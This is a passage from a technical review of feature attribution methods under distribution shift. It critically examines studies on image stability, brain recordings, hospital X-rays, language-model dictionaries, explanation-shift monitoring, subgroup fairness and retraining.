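Gupta and colleagues also expect too much of an explanation. They argue that when a model predicts "cat", the map should consistently highlight features such as ears and whiskers, even if the photograph shows a dog. But if the model predicted "cat" because of a sofa in the photograph, the map should highlight the sofa. Similarly, a photograph of a sweet pepper contains no bird for a bird classifier's map to highlight, so a fragmented map may correctly show what the classifier relied on.

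Their method estimates how much the output varies when the network's weights change at random, and gives priority to regions with steady results. Comparisons with its predecessors are fair when they use the same photographs. For bird species, it raised Insertion on every set when both methods divided the images in the same way, for example from 0.523 to 0.556 on NABirds. For an object detector, it also raised Insertion but usually worsened Deletion, which rose from 0.073 to 0.126 on familiar images.

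### Photographs with unchanged predictions

Researchers can compare attribution maps before and after a change to the image instead of scoring faithfulness. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, did this for about 70,000 images from three datasets, using three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny) and one vision transformer (ViT-B/16). They rotated each image by 15 degrees, moved it sideways by 20 pixels, brightened it by 50%, added noise, or compressed it heavily as a JPEG. They compared the maps only if the network's predicted class stayed the same.

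Their stability score averages three measures, each between 0 and 1: how similar the maps look, how well the ranking of all the values agrees, and how far the 100 highest values overlap. Grad-CAM, which they tested alongside Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP (a sampling approximation to SHAP based on gradients) and LIME, builds a coarse map from the activity in one of the network's last layers. On ImageNet, the dataset on which the networks were originally trained, the scores average as follows over the four networks:

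| Method | After noise | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| LIME | 0.50 | 0.39 |

The table leaves out movement, brightening and compression because they changed almost every prediction. According to the supplement to the *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, 71% of ImageNet predictions stayed the same after noise and 55% after rotation, but fewer than 0.1% did after the other three changes. Without the filter, nearly every comparison for those three would have been between explanations of different predictions.

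These figures are suspiciously low, because moving a 224-pixel-wide image by 20 pixels would not normally change nearly every prediction. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the black strip left by the move confuses the networks, but rotation also leaves black corners, and most predictions stayed the same after rotation. A software error is therefore worth ruling out.

The paper's summary figures also conflict with the supplement. The paper gives 30.9% as the average share of predictions that survived rotation, but the correct average is 49%. The lower figure matches the supplement only if all the ImageNet results count as zero. The paper's overall ImageNet figure of 63.3% leaves out the three changes that almost no image survived, and including them gives about 25%. The paper reports that every condition kept at least 553 pairs of images, but 0.1% of the 10,000 images in the smallest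 dataset is only 10. Grad-CAM ranks first on all three datasets in both documents, so that result is more credible than the individual numbers. The order of the other methods is less certain, because the paper ranks LIME last on every dataset, but in the supplement LIME averages slightly higher than GradientSHAP on one of them.

Even a reliable ranking of stability would not show which method is best. A method that returned the same map for every image would score 1 for stability. Grad-CAM's lead comes partly from its low resolution. Its maps have only 7 × 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide, and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar note that this coarseness absorbs small disturbances. They also state that stability doesn't imply faithfulness.

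They also conclude that rotation exposes more instability than noise does, and that tests using only noise overestimate how robust attributions are. But they did not rotate the original map before comparing it with the new one, so the comparison can count the object's movement as instability. A point 80 pixels from the center moves by about 21 pixels when the image turns by 15 degrees. Even if an attribution followed the object perfectly, its 100 highest values could therefore all be at different pixels from the original's. Rotating the original map first would show how much of the difference between 0.67 and 0.48 remains.

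The filter also prevents a fair comparison between networks, because it kept 68% of ImageNet images after rotation for ConvNeXt-Tiny and only 36% for ViT-B/16. If the images it keeps are mostly easy ones, the network with fewer images left gets an easier test. The four methods can still be compared with each other, because they explain the same remaining images.

### Brain recordings scaled in two ways

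Attribution maps are easiest to align when the same input appears twice, encoded differently. *Measuring Robustness of Speech Recognition from MEG Signals Under Distribution Shift* (Chien, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses data designed this way. Its networks use half a second of magnetic brain activity, recorded in 306 channels, to predict which speech sound a person is hearing. The validation and test sets contain the same recordings, but the validation set uses the training data's averages and spreads for scaling, while the test set uses its own.

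The change of scale lowered the best plain convolutional network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that weighs all 39 sounds equally, from 72.0% to 47.5%. With instance normalization, which rescales each recording by its own average and spread, the same network's score fell only from 62.8% to 61.0%.

Chien and colleagues then computed, for each layer, how strongly the output for the correct sound responds to changes in that layer's activity, and correlated these values between the two versions of each recording. The values measure the output's sensitivity to layer activity, not to input features. The correlations averaged 0.38 to 0.55 for three networks without instance normalization, and 0.96 to 1.00 with it. Chien and colleagues interpret high correlations as a sign of stable model behavior, and networks with higher correlations did lose less accuracy.

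The near-perfect agreement follows mostly from algebra. If the two scalings differ by a factor a > 0 and a constant c in each channel, instance normalization cancels both:

$$\frac{(a x + c) - \text{mean}(a x + c)}{\text{sd}(a x + c)} = \frac{a\,(x - \text{mean}(x))}{a\,\text{sd}(x)} = \frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\text{sd}(x)}$$

If normalization removes the shift, the network receives the same numbers for the original and shifted inputs, so an exact method must return the same scores. Without normalization, the network receives different numbers. Kindermans and colleagues adjusted their network's weights to match the recoded digits, but nobody has made that adjustment here. The explanations should therefore change along with the predictions, and the low correlations show that the network is fragile rather than that the explanations are faulty.

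The inputs also shifted because Chien and colleagues trained the networks on averages of 100 recordings of the same sound but computed the sensitivities on single recordings. On single recordings from the test set, the best plain network had an F1 of only 2.7%, and instance normalization raised it to 4.0%. The correlations are therefore based on sensitivities to inputs that the networks could hardly classify.

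### X-rays from other hospitals

Doctors may use a saliency map to judge whether to trust a prediction, so it matters to hospitals whether explanations carry over to different inputs. Stability can vary widely even within one type of explanation. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) added a date or a hospital logo to photographs of the retina and measured the overlap between the explanations before and after the change, from 0 to 1. With one of its two models, explanations of the optic disc scored 0.96 to 0.98 on all four datasets after the date was added, but only 0.45 on one dataset after the logo was added. With the other model, they generally scored between 0.43 and 0.67. Low overlap indicates a problem with the model if the model has started to use the logo, and otherwise a problem with the explanation.

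Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) ran the most thorough test across hospitals in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. Without retraining, they applied both to other X-rays from the NIH and to X-rays from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a given finding, such as an enlarged heart, and 41,760 of these were on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi.

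They summarized each map by its enrichment, which is the share of the attribution inside the chest divided by the share of the image the chest covers. A value of 1 means the map is no more concentrated on the chest than a uniform map. They expected enrichment to fall at new hospitals.

Across all the findings the DenseNet reported, Grad-CAM enrichment barely changed (by −0.01 at both external sites). But it fell significantly for five of six individual findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and rose for none. Chapagai and colleagues attribute the difference between the overall and individual results to the mix of cases. Suppose enrichment averages 1.8 for one finding and 1.4 for another, and the two are equally common. If both averages fall by 0.1 at a new hospital while the share of the first finding rises to 75%, the overall average stays at 1.6, so an analyst who checked only that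 average would wrongly conclude that the explanations had not changed.

For the vision transformer, by contrast, overall enrichment rose by 0.20 at Stanford, while in Hanoi enrichment fell for four findings and rose for two. A monitoring system could use such changes to detect that images come from a new hospital. But it couldn't use them to tell whether the predictions have become less reliable, because the direction of the changes depends on the finding and the network.

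Chapagai and colleagues also asked whether enrichment separates correct reports from false alarms. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct report scores higher than a randomly chosen false alarm, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The DenseNet's confidence is the distance between its output and the threshold for reporting a finding.

| Hospital | Enrichment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
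| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The same enrichment score thus means different things in different hospitals. When Chapagai and colleagues held confidence constant, NIH reports with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong. An error detector fitted at NIH gave enrichment a weight of −0.07, while one fitted in Hanoi gave it a weight of 0.35. When they used the NIH detector in Hanoi, adding enrichment lowered the detector's score by 0.023. Adding enrichment did not reliably improve the detector fitted in Hanoi either.

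Much of this reversal also comes from the mix of cases. Within single findings, enrichment was nearly useless at both sites, with a median score of 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. It looked informative in Hanoi largely because the network happened to be right more often on the findings with concentrated maps. Hospitals that compare their explanations with each other's should therefore do so finding by finding.

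How well the maps locate abnormalities is harder to compare across hospitals, because the Stanford radiologists traced outlines while the marks at the other hospitals were boxes, and the mix of findings differed. The peak of the DenseNet's map fell on the marked abnormality in 49% of cases at NIH, 54% at Stanford and 33% in Hanoi. It is safer to compare the map with radiologists on the same cases. For 520 findings at Stanford, the DenseNet's map hit the abnormality 57.5% of the time, against 88.8% for radiologists marking a single point.

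### Dictionary-based explanations of language models

Some explanations give scores to patterns inside a model instead of to its inputs. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the model's internal activity h at one layer as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx W z + b$$

The columns of W are the directions, and z gives the strength of each direction, most of which are zero. A related tool, the transcoder, predicts a layer's output in this form from the layer's input. Researchers then estimate how much each direction contributes to the model's answer. They learn the dictionary from a sample of texts, so these explanations depend on that sample even if the analyst never chooses a reference.

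*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a fixed dictionary explains a model's activity when the texts change. This activity is usually concentrated in a few directions, which new texts can rotate. If the dictionary covers a single direction and the activity now lies at an angle θ to it, the dictionary captures cos²θ of the activity's squared length, which is 75% at 30 degrees and 25% at 60 degrees. The explanation misses the rest, however strongly the model relies on it.

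They measured the rotation in two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. The new texts were web pages from after the models' training, financial filings, and prompts designed to provoke false statements. The overlap between the 64 main directions of the dictionary and the 64 most active directions of the model follows from the distances they report:

| Dictionary | Original texts | Newer web pages | Financial filings | Provoking prompts |
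|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder, GPT-2 | 73% | 70% | 25% | 22% |
| Transcoder, Pythia | 53% | 41% | 10% | 15% |
| Autoencoder, GPT-2 | 26% | 26% | 6% | 6% |
| Autoencoder, Pythia | 23% | 19% | 4% | 5% |

The passage of time did little harm compared with a change of subject or style. The autoencoders overlapped poorly even with the model's activity on the original texts, so shift explains only part of the poor overlap. For filings and provoking prompts, 64 better-chosen directions would have captured more than 99% of the activity that the dictionary's 64 main directions missed.

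It is less clear whether the rotation makes the explanations less faithful. Lim and colleagues removed the 32 strongest dictionary features and measured the drop in the model's output, relative to the drop from removing all the features. For GPT-2's transcoder, this ratio was nearly the same on newer web pages (1.02) and filings (1.03), although the overlap was 70% on the web pages and 25% on the filings. The ratio was 0.74 on the provoking prompts. The main comparisons include neither scores on the original texts nor random features, so they don't show how far faithfulness fell. Scores of this kind are also hard to compare between domains.

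Lim and colleagues' remedy rotates the dictionary toward the newly active directions and then refits it, using about 2,000 samples of activity from the new texts. It takes less than three seconds and raised the score on the provoking prompts from 0.74 to 0.96. Rotation alone aligned the dictionary perfectly but lowered the score to 0.44, so alignment is not enough to improve the score. Comparisons on the same texts are fair in principle, but Lim and colleagues chose their method's settings partly by its faithfulness on other texts from the same source.

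Adapting the dictionary makes explanations harder to compare across domains. The features keep their numbers and strengths, but their directions change, and Lim and colleagues warn that the same strengths don't guarantee the same meaning. In one prompt where the model predicts the word "American", they measured how much three features together favored words for nationalities over other words. The total was −0.55 with the original dictionary and +1.39 with the adapted one, even though the prompt, model and feature strengths were the same. An analyst who uses the original dictionary for old texts and an adapted one for new texts could mistake such a reversal for a change in the model's behavior.

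## Attributions across subgroups and deployment populations

A lender may wait years to learn whether this month's applicants repay, but it can compute their attributions immediately. A change in the attributions can therefore be an early sign that the mix of applicants has changed. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, define explanation shift as a difference between the distributions of a model's attributions on its training data and on new data.

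To detect the shift, they compute attributions for the new cases and for old cases held out of training. They then train a second model, the detector, to tell whether a case is old or new from its attributions. They measure the shift by the detector's AUC, the probability that it rates a random new case as more likely to be new than a random old case. An AUC of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means it separates old from new perfectly. The detector's weights show which features' attributions distinguish new cases from old ones.

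### Equal predictions, different attributions

Their clearest example is the model f = x₁ + x₂. In the training data, x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2. In the new data, the two features swap ranges. The sum has the same distribution both times, so an analyst who monitors only the predictions will notice nothing. With the training data as the reference, the scores are x₁ − 0.5 and x₂ − 1.5:

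| Data | Scores for x₁ | Scores for x₂ | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 1 to 3 |
| New data, old reference | 0.5 to 1.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 1 to 3 |
| New data, new reference | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 1 to 3 |

With the old reference, the old and new scores don't overlap, so a detector can reach an AUC of 1. With a reference drawn from the new data, the shift disappears. (Mougan and colleagues use the feature values themselves as scores, which amounts to a fixed baseline of zero.)

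With a fixed reference, attributions can't stay the same when the predictions change, because completeness makes the scores sum to the prediction minus a constant. Redrawing the reference removes this guarantee, which is why the lender's chart of average scores could stay flat while applicants' time in the job rose.

Monitoring attributions also avoids some false alarms. In a simulation, Mougan and colleagues trained a model to predict x₁x₂ and then added 1 to every value of an unrelated third feature. A test on the inputs detected the change, while the attributions and predictions stayed the same.

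In another simulation, they raised the correlation between x₁ and x₂ from 0 to 0.2 without changing either feature's own distribution. With 50,000 cases from each population, tests on the separate features found no difference (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but tests on their SHAP scores gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. This is because the model is the product x₁x₂. With independent reference features that average zero, each score is x₁x₂/2, so its average rises from 0 to 0.1 when the correlation rises. Using a reference from the new population would subtract that 0.1 and leave only a small change in the shape of the score distribution.

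### Experiments on census data

In a test on real data, Mougan and colleagues trained models on data from White Americans to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then mixed growing shares of another ethnic group into the new data. The detector's signal rose almost in proportion to the share, with a correlation of 0.98, but a standard test on the raw inputs reached 0.99. Attributions did not make this shift easier to detect, though they could help show which of the changed features mattered to the model.

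The explanation-shift signal did better in a simulation that changed only a correlation between features. Its correlation with the size of the change was 0.99, compared with 0.01 for a test on separate inputs. The best prediction-based measure reached 0.97, so the gain over monitoring predictions was small.

These figures measure how steadily the signal grows rather than how strong it is. For one shift in the income data, the AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.63 across 42 combinations of model and detector. An AUC of 0.55 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which detector produced it. Decision trees with one or two levels of splits showed no shift.

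Mougan and colleagues also trained an income model on Californians from 2014 and applied it to people from several states and Puerto Rico in 2018. Californians from 2018 were the hardest to distinguish from the original population. Puerto Ricans were the easiest, mainly because of the scores for place of birth. An earlier preprint by Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), also called *Explanation Shift*, found the same order for a model that predicts long commutes, with citizenship as the main feature distinguishing Puerto Ricans.

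None of this shows that the predictions got worse in Puerto Rico. According to the preprint, the method cannot detect concept shift or predict a loss of accuracy, because both depend on outcomes that the analyst doesn't have.

### What the detector must hold fixed

An analyst can trace explanation shift to the inputs only if the model, the attribution method, the reference and the way of filling in missing features all stay the same. Mougan and colleagues derive an example in which a linear model's attribution scores change when two features become correlated, but only because the derivation uses conditional values computed from the new data.

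Their preprint used a version of TreeSHAP that weights each branch of a tree by the number of training cases that went down it, so the reference stays fixed automatically. The reference varies when software samples a new one for each batch. Suppose years in the job have a standard deviation of 2, and the lender's software draws 100 reference cases each month. Each sample's average has a standard error of 0.2 years. Since the weight is 2, two months' scores will typically differ by about 0.6 points even if the applicants are the same. Explaining more applicants doesn't reduce this difference, and in a large batch it will be statistically significant and look like a shift. Reusing one reference sample fixes this, as it does in comparisons between two inputs.

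### Which shifted features do the damage

Amazon and Google both offer tools that monitor attributions and treat changes in them as a sign that performance may be falling. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) objects that it is unclear when such changes reliably signal a loss of performance, and proposes attributing the estimated change in the model's error instead.

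The Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE) method first matches each new case with an old one, choosing the matches that minimize the total distance between the two datasets. It assumes that each new case has the same outcome as its match. Then it computes Shapley values with the model's error as the payoff. A "present" feature takes its value from the new case, and a "missing" feature takes its value from the matched old case.

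Suppose the lender's new record (0, 5) matches an old applicant at (3, 4) whose actual outcome was 10. Perhaps the software has begun to enter missing job data as zero. The model's output falls from 10 to 5, so its squared error rises from 0 to 25. If only a had changed, the output would be 4 and the error 36. If only b had changed, they would be 11 and 1. The Shapley values are

$$\phi_a = \tfrac12(36 - 0) + \tfrac12(25 - 1) = 30, \qquad \phi_b = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(25 - 36) = -5$$

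The change in a caused all the harm, and the change in b offset part of it. Ordinary SHAP scores would change by −6 for a and +1 for b, which shows that both features changed but not that one change hurt and the other helped.

Decker and colleagues tested XPE on four image datasets with eight kinds of simulated damage, such as specks on the lens. They undid the damage in some pixels and recorded how much performance recovered. The recovery's correlation with those pixels' XPE scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.82, while its correlation with differences in their ordinary attributions ranged from −0.01 to 0.32. XPE had an advantage because its scores measure nearly the same quantity as the test. Still, the result is good evidence that a large change in a feature's attribution doesn't mean that the feature's shift is harmful.

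XPE's weak point is its assumption that a new input has the same outcome as the earlier input it is matched to. Specks on a lens don't change which digit is in the photograph, and more than 85% of the matches had the right label. After a recession, however, a new applicant may default even though a similar earlier applicant repaid. XPE would then use the wrong outcome and miss the loss of accuracy.

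### Attributions in protected groups

Performance rarely falls evenly across subgroups after a shift. Singh, Xia and colleagues note in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* that some subgroups may lose much of their accuracy while others lose none. An analyst can also compare subgroups directly, for example by using data from men and women instead of old and new data.

The thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* uses this comparison to define equal treatment, which requires attributions to be statistically independent of the protected group. The test again uses a classifier, here trained to predict a person's group from their attributions. With a shared reference, this requirement is stricter than demographic parity, which requires only that predictions have the same average or distribution in each group. If men have the first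 pair of ranges in the swapped-range example and women the second, their predictions have the same distribution, but the classifier can identify every person's sex from their attributions.

"Equal treatment" is a questionable name for this test. The model x₁ + x₂ applies one formula to everybody and fails only because men and women have different inputs. Popoola and Sheppard's fairness condition compares only people with the same task-relevant features, and the model satisfies it if both features are relevant. But they also propose an axiom that the overall distribution of explanations should not vary systematically between groups, which the model violates. A lender using a linear model can meet both requirements only by ignoring every feature whose distribution differs between the groups.

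Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024) search for the groups instead of choosing them in advance. Their algorithm, described in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, looks for the group, defined by a combination of protected characteristics, whose average score for some feature differs most from the overall average. In COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, the number of prior offenses had much larger scores in a group of mostly Native American and African American men that made up about 9% of the data. The model was about 1% less accurate for this group. Training a separate model for the group raised accuracy by 7% and lowered the false positive rate by 7.5%, which suggests that prior offenses and other features predict reoffending differently in this group.

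The gap in scores alone could not have established that. Chang and colleagues warn that a disparity may come from a correlation between the feature and the group, so it does not prove bias. They also report disparities as ratios, such as age being 225 times more important in one group than overall. These ratios are hard to interpret because positive and negative scores cancel in the overall average. In an additive model, every feature's average SHAP score over the reference population is exactly zero.

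Their variant for linear regression instead fits the regression to the subgroup and compares the coefficients with those for the full data. A difference means that the feature and the outcome are related differently in the subgroup, at least given the other features in the regression.

### Whether explanations fit each group equally well

Two groups' attributions may also differ in quality. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, studied fidelity, which is how closely a simple explanation model reproduces the outputs of the model it explains. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on each of four datasets. They explained both with LIME and SHAP, and with two simple models that imitate the original everywhere, a small decision tree and a sum of curves. The table gives the results for LIME and the neural networks, in percentage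 points:

| Outcome (number of cases) | Groups | Agreement: worst group below average | Agreement: gap between groups | AUC: gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income (48,842) | Sex | 6.9 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| Passing the bar exam (20,427) | Five racial groups | 21.4 | 12.2 | 6.6 |
| Death in intensive care (21,139) | Sex | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Reoffending (6,150) | Two racial groups | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

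Agreement is the share of people for whom the explanation model and the network reach the same decision. AUC here measures how well the explanation model ranks people who receive a positive decision from the network above the rest. The paper's summary reports gaps of up to 7% between subgroups, measured by AUC, and up to 21% from the average, measured by agreement. The agreement gap between subgroups also reached 21 points. For logistic regression, LIME's agreement gaps did not exceed 2.4 points.

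The worse-explained of two groups can be the larger one. If it makes up a share p of the data and the groups' fidelity differs by D, its fidelity is (1 − p)D below the average. In the income data, that gap is 6.9 and the difference between groups is 20.6, so p is about two thirds, which is the share of men in that dataset.

Agreement can also differ between groups when the errors are the same size. Suppose the explanation model's output is 0.1 too high for everybody and the threshold is 0.5. A man with a prediction of 0.45 gets the wrong decision (0.55), while a woman with a prediction of 0.2 gets the right one (0.3). This may account for part of the 20.6-point gap, because the average error differed by only 0.8 points between the sexes. But errors in opposite directions cancel in that average, so the size of the errors may have differed by more.

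Fidelity matters for audits that rely on the explanation model. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that such an audit misstates the gap between two groups' average predictions by exactly the difference between the explanation model's average errors on those groups. If a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and the explanation model approves 60% and 50%, the auditor will see a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 20.

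SHAP had no fidelity gaps when it used all the features, because completeness forces its scores to add up to the model's output. This doesn't mean SHAP explains both groups equally well, since the attributions (4, 3) and (0, 3) each add up too. Gaps appeared when the researchers kept only some of the features, as people often do to make explanations readable.

Attempts to close the gaps had mixed results. Refitting LIME with more weight on the cases it had got wrong reduced the AUC gaps for three of the four neural networks, but some gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. Training a fairer network on the bar exam data cut the decision tree's agreement gap from 7.4 points to 0.8. However, the new network predicted a pass for more than 99% of students, so an explanation model that always predicts a pass would have matched it almost perfectly for every group.

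In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured stability (whether similar inputs get similar scores), consistency (whether repeated runs agree) and sparsity (how many features get a substantial score), as well as fidelity. They compared two groups in each of three datasets, using six attribution methods and two models. Of 162 comparisons, 30 (18.5%) showed a significant difference between the groups, including 11 of 36 for sparsity and 1 of 36 for consistency. Chance alone would produce up to about eight. Each test compared averages from five random splits of the same dataset. The splits share many people, so an accidental difference between the groups is likely to recur in several of them.

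Some of the significant gaps that Dai and colleagues found probably reflect the model or the inputs rather than the explanations. One of their fidelity measures adds noise to all but the five top-scored features and records how much the prediction changes. On German credit data, plain gradients of a logistic regression scored significantly differently on this measure for men and women. But those gradients are proportional to the model's weights, so they rank the features in the same order for everybody, and there was no gap when they were compared directly with the weights. Like comprehensiveness, the measure also depends on how confident the model is, so it can differ between groups with equally good explanations. Dai and colleagues make a similar point about sparsity, where a gap may be accurate because the model relies on more features for one group.

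### Telling the three findings apart

Attributions can differ between groups because the groups have different inputs, because the model treats them differently, or because the explanation fits one of them worse. Suppose the lender has two equally large groups, A and B, and a shared reference that averages one year in the job.

First, suppose the model is f = 2a + b for everybody, where a is tenure in years, and average tenure is one year in group A and three in group B. The average attribution scores for tenure are 0 in A and 4 in B. But if the lender plots each person's score against their tenure, both groups lie on the same line, 2(a − 1).

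Now suppose both groups average one year of tenure, but the model is 2a + b for A and a + b for B. The average score for tenure is 0 in both groups, so comparing averages finds no difference. In the plot, the slopes are 1.75 for A and 1.25 for B, while the real slopes are 2 and 1. The plot shows only half the difference because SHAP splits the interaction equally between tenure and the feature that records the group. Rerunning the model with the group switched shows the whole effect, which is 3 points for somebody with three years in the job.

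An explanation model that fits one group perfectly can fit another poorly, as the network that goes flat at 1 shows. A straight-line explanation model fitted to a group with values below 1 matches the network exactly for that group, but for someone in another group with x = 2, it gives 2 where the network gives 1.

| Finding | Scores plotted against the feature | Model rerun with the group switched | Explanation model's error |
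|---|---|---|---|
| Different inputs | Same line, different parts of it | No change | Similar in both groups |
| Different treatment by the model | Different lines | Output changes | Similar in both groups |
| Worse fit for one group | Lines may differ | No change | Larger in one group |

Each check can mislead. The lines also differ if the feature interacts with another feature whose values differ between the groups, as months of saving did with the monthly amount. The lender should therefore compare people who match on every feature the model uses. It should also measure errors on the model's outputs, not on its yes/no decisions, as the 0.1 example showed.

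The measures that Popoola and Sheppard survey also differ in what they hold fixed. Some compare group averages and hold nothing else fixed. One compares matched pairs of people, and another switches a person's group while keeping their other features fixed. Switching the group misses discrimination through proxies. If a lender deletes ethnicity but keeps the postal code, two people who differ only in ethnicity get the same output, even if the postal code is a proxy for ethnicity. Whether that counts as equal treatment depends on whether the postal code is a legitimate reason for the decision, which no attribution can determine.

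They also argue that explanation methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs can never certify fairness. A company could build a model that gives fair results on the inputs an auditor's software tries and unfair results for real applicants. This is a worst case, and an honest lender can still learn from the checks above. An outside auditor who suspects deception would need to inspect the model itself.

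## Retraining and adapting the model after a shift

Lenders often respond to a shift by retraining their model, so attributions from before and after describe different functions. In a linear model, a new weight on a feature such as tenure changes the slope of that feature's SHAP score, which breaks metric invariance even if the analyst keeps the same reference and the same applicants. Tenure may now predict repayment differently, or training may have produced another of many equally good models, and it is harder to tell which explains the new weight.

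### Equally accurate models with different attributions

When every applicant's tenure equals their time at the address, 2a + b and 3a make the same predictions, and which one training produces can depend on the random starting weights. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Because the two columns are identical, both weights always move by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. If any two weights that sum to 3 fit the data, starting weights of (0.5, −0.5) end at (2, 1), while (1.5, −1.5) ends at (3, 0). The applicant at (4, 4) then gets attributions of either (6, 3) or (9, 0), as before. Adding weight decay shrinks the difference toward zero, so training ends near (1.5, 1.5) from any start.

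Real columns are rarely identical, but when columns are correlated, similarly accurate models can still rely on different ones. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of random choices in training. For each of five datasets, they trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the training cases, only in dropout (which switches off random neurons during training), or in all three. They compared the top-scored features of pairs of networks that were similarly accurate and predicted the same class. On the three tabular datasets, varying the starting weights generally gave the least overlap, and varying all three gave similar results. The differences were smaller on the two image datasets, but these also used another kind of network, so the reason is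 unclear.

The type of model also affects the attributions. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets and compared their SHAP scores wherever all five predicted the same label. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. On census data, the top features for XGBoost, a tree-based model, were consistently marital status, relationship and occupation, while those for the logistic regression were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would therefore see a warning sign only in the logistic regression's explanation.

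Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to the type of model rather than chance in training, because two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1. That control is weak, since XGBoost makes no random choices with its default settings, so the two models were presumably identical. In a separate comparison, pairs of neural networks had correlations below 0.5 in 34% of cases, not far from the 40% to 49% for pairs of models of different types. Models that predict the same labels can also produce different outputs. If two models return the same number for every input, including the artificial inputs used to compute SHAP, their exact SHAP scores must agree, whatever their type.

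A single training setting can have the same effect. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2025) fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumors from normal tissue, using 100 strengths of weight decay on each of 100 splits of the data. Average accuracy differed by only 0.21 percentage points between strong and weak weight decay, yet the gene HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important in 73 of 100 splits with strong decay and in none with weak decay. Averaging the explanations over many strengths, as biologists often do, did not remove the dependence on this setting. The averaged list mostly matched one of the fitted models, and which one depended on the range of strengths tried.

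Even a new sample from the same population can change which features look important. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, split each dataset into training and test cases 100 times, retrained the models and compared the overall feature rankings. The rankings were often unstable, and less stable than the predictions. On one genetic dataset, a method that scores a random forest's features by shuffling their values gave rankings with an average overlap above 0.9 (1 means identical), while every other method stayed below 0.3. More accurate models did not generally have more stable rankings. For methods such as SHAP, Gan and colleagues summed the scores over the training cases, so the explained inputs changed along with the model. Still, a changed ranking after retraining is weak evidence of a shift, because rankings also change without one.

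### How much retraining changes the gradient

For an applicant, an unstable explanation can be costly. Somebody who is told that a low income caused a rejection may earn more, reapply, and find that the retrained model relies on credit history. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, asked which choices in training keep explanations stable. Their theory covers gradients and has two steps. The first limits how far the model's parameters θ move when training continues on new data:

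$$\|\theta_2 - \theta_1\| \le \sqrt{\frac{L\; d(D_1, D_2)}{\gamma}} + C$$

Here d is the distance between the old and new datasets when their inputs are paired as closely as possible. L is the maximum rate at which the old model's output changes with its input, γ is the strength of weight decay, and C is a constant that depends on the problem. Quadrupling the weight decay halves the first term.

The second step turns the movement of the parameters into a change in the gradient:

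$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\|\nabla_x f(x;\theta_1) - \nabla_x f(x;\theta_2)\| \le \Lambda\,\|\theta_2 - \theta_1\|$$

Λ measures how sensitive the gradient is to the parameters. For a network with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, Meyer and colleagues show that Λ grows with the size of the weights and with the curvature of the activation function that each neuron applies to its input. A smoother activation function therefore gives a lower limit.

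Two of the theory's assumptions matter for interpreting a changed attribution. The theory assumes that training has a unique solution for each dataset, which rules out the choice between (2, 1) and (3, 0). It also uses a distance d that does not measure changes in outcomes. If the applicants stayed the same but began to repay differently, d would be zero and C would have to account for the whole change. The bound is therefore not very informative about concept shift, where the explanation should change.

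The experiments used networks with five layers of 50 neurons. In one, the old data on countries' life expectancy ended before 2012 and the new data covered all years. The table gives the average change in the gradient:

| Training choice | Continued training | Retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 0.201 | 0.295 |
| Weight decay 0.001 | 0.122 | 0.150 |
| Weight decay 0.001, smoother activation | 0.070 | 0.076 |
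| Weight decay 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

Part of this improvement may be due to scale. Weight decay tends to flatten a model, and halving every gradient also halves the difference between any two of them. But Meyer and colleagues also compared the five top-scored features and their signs, which don't depend on scale, and these also agreed more under heavier weight decay and with smoother activations.

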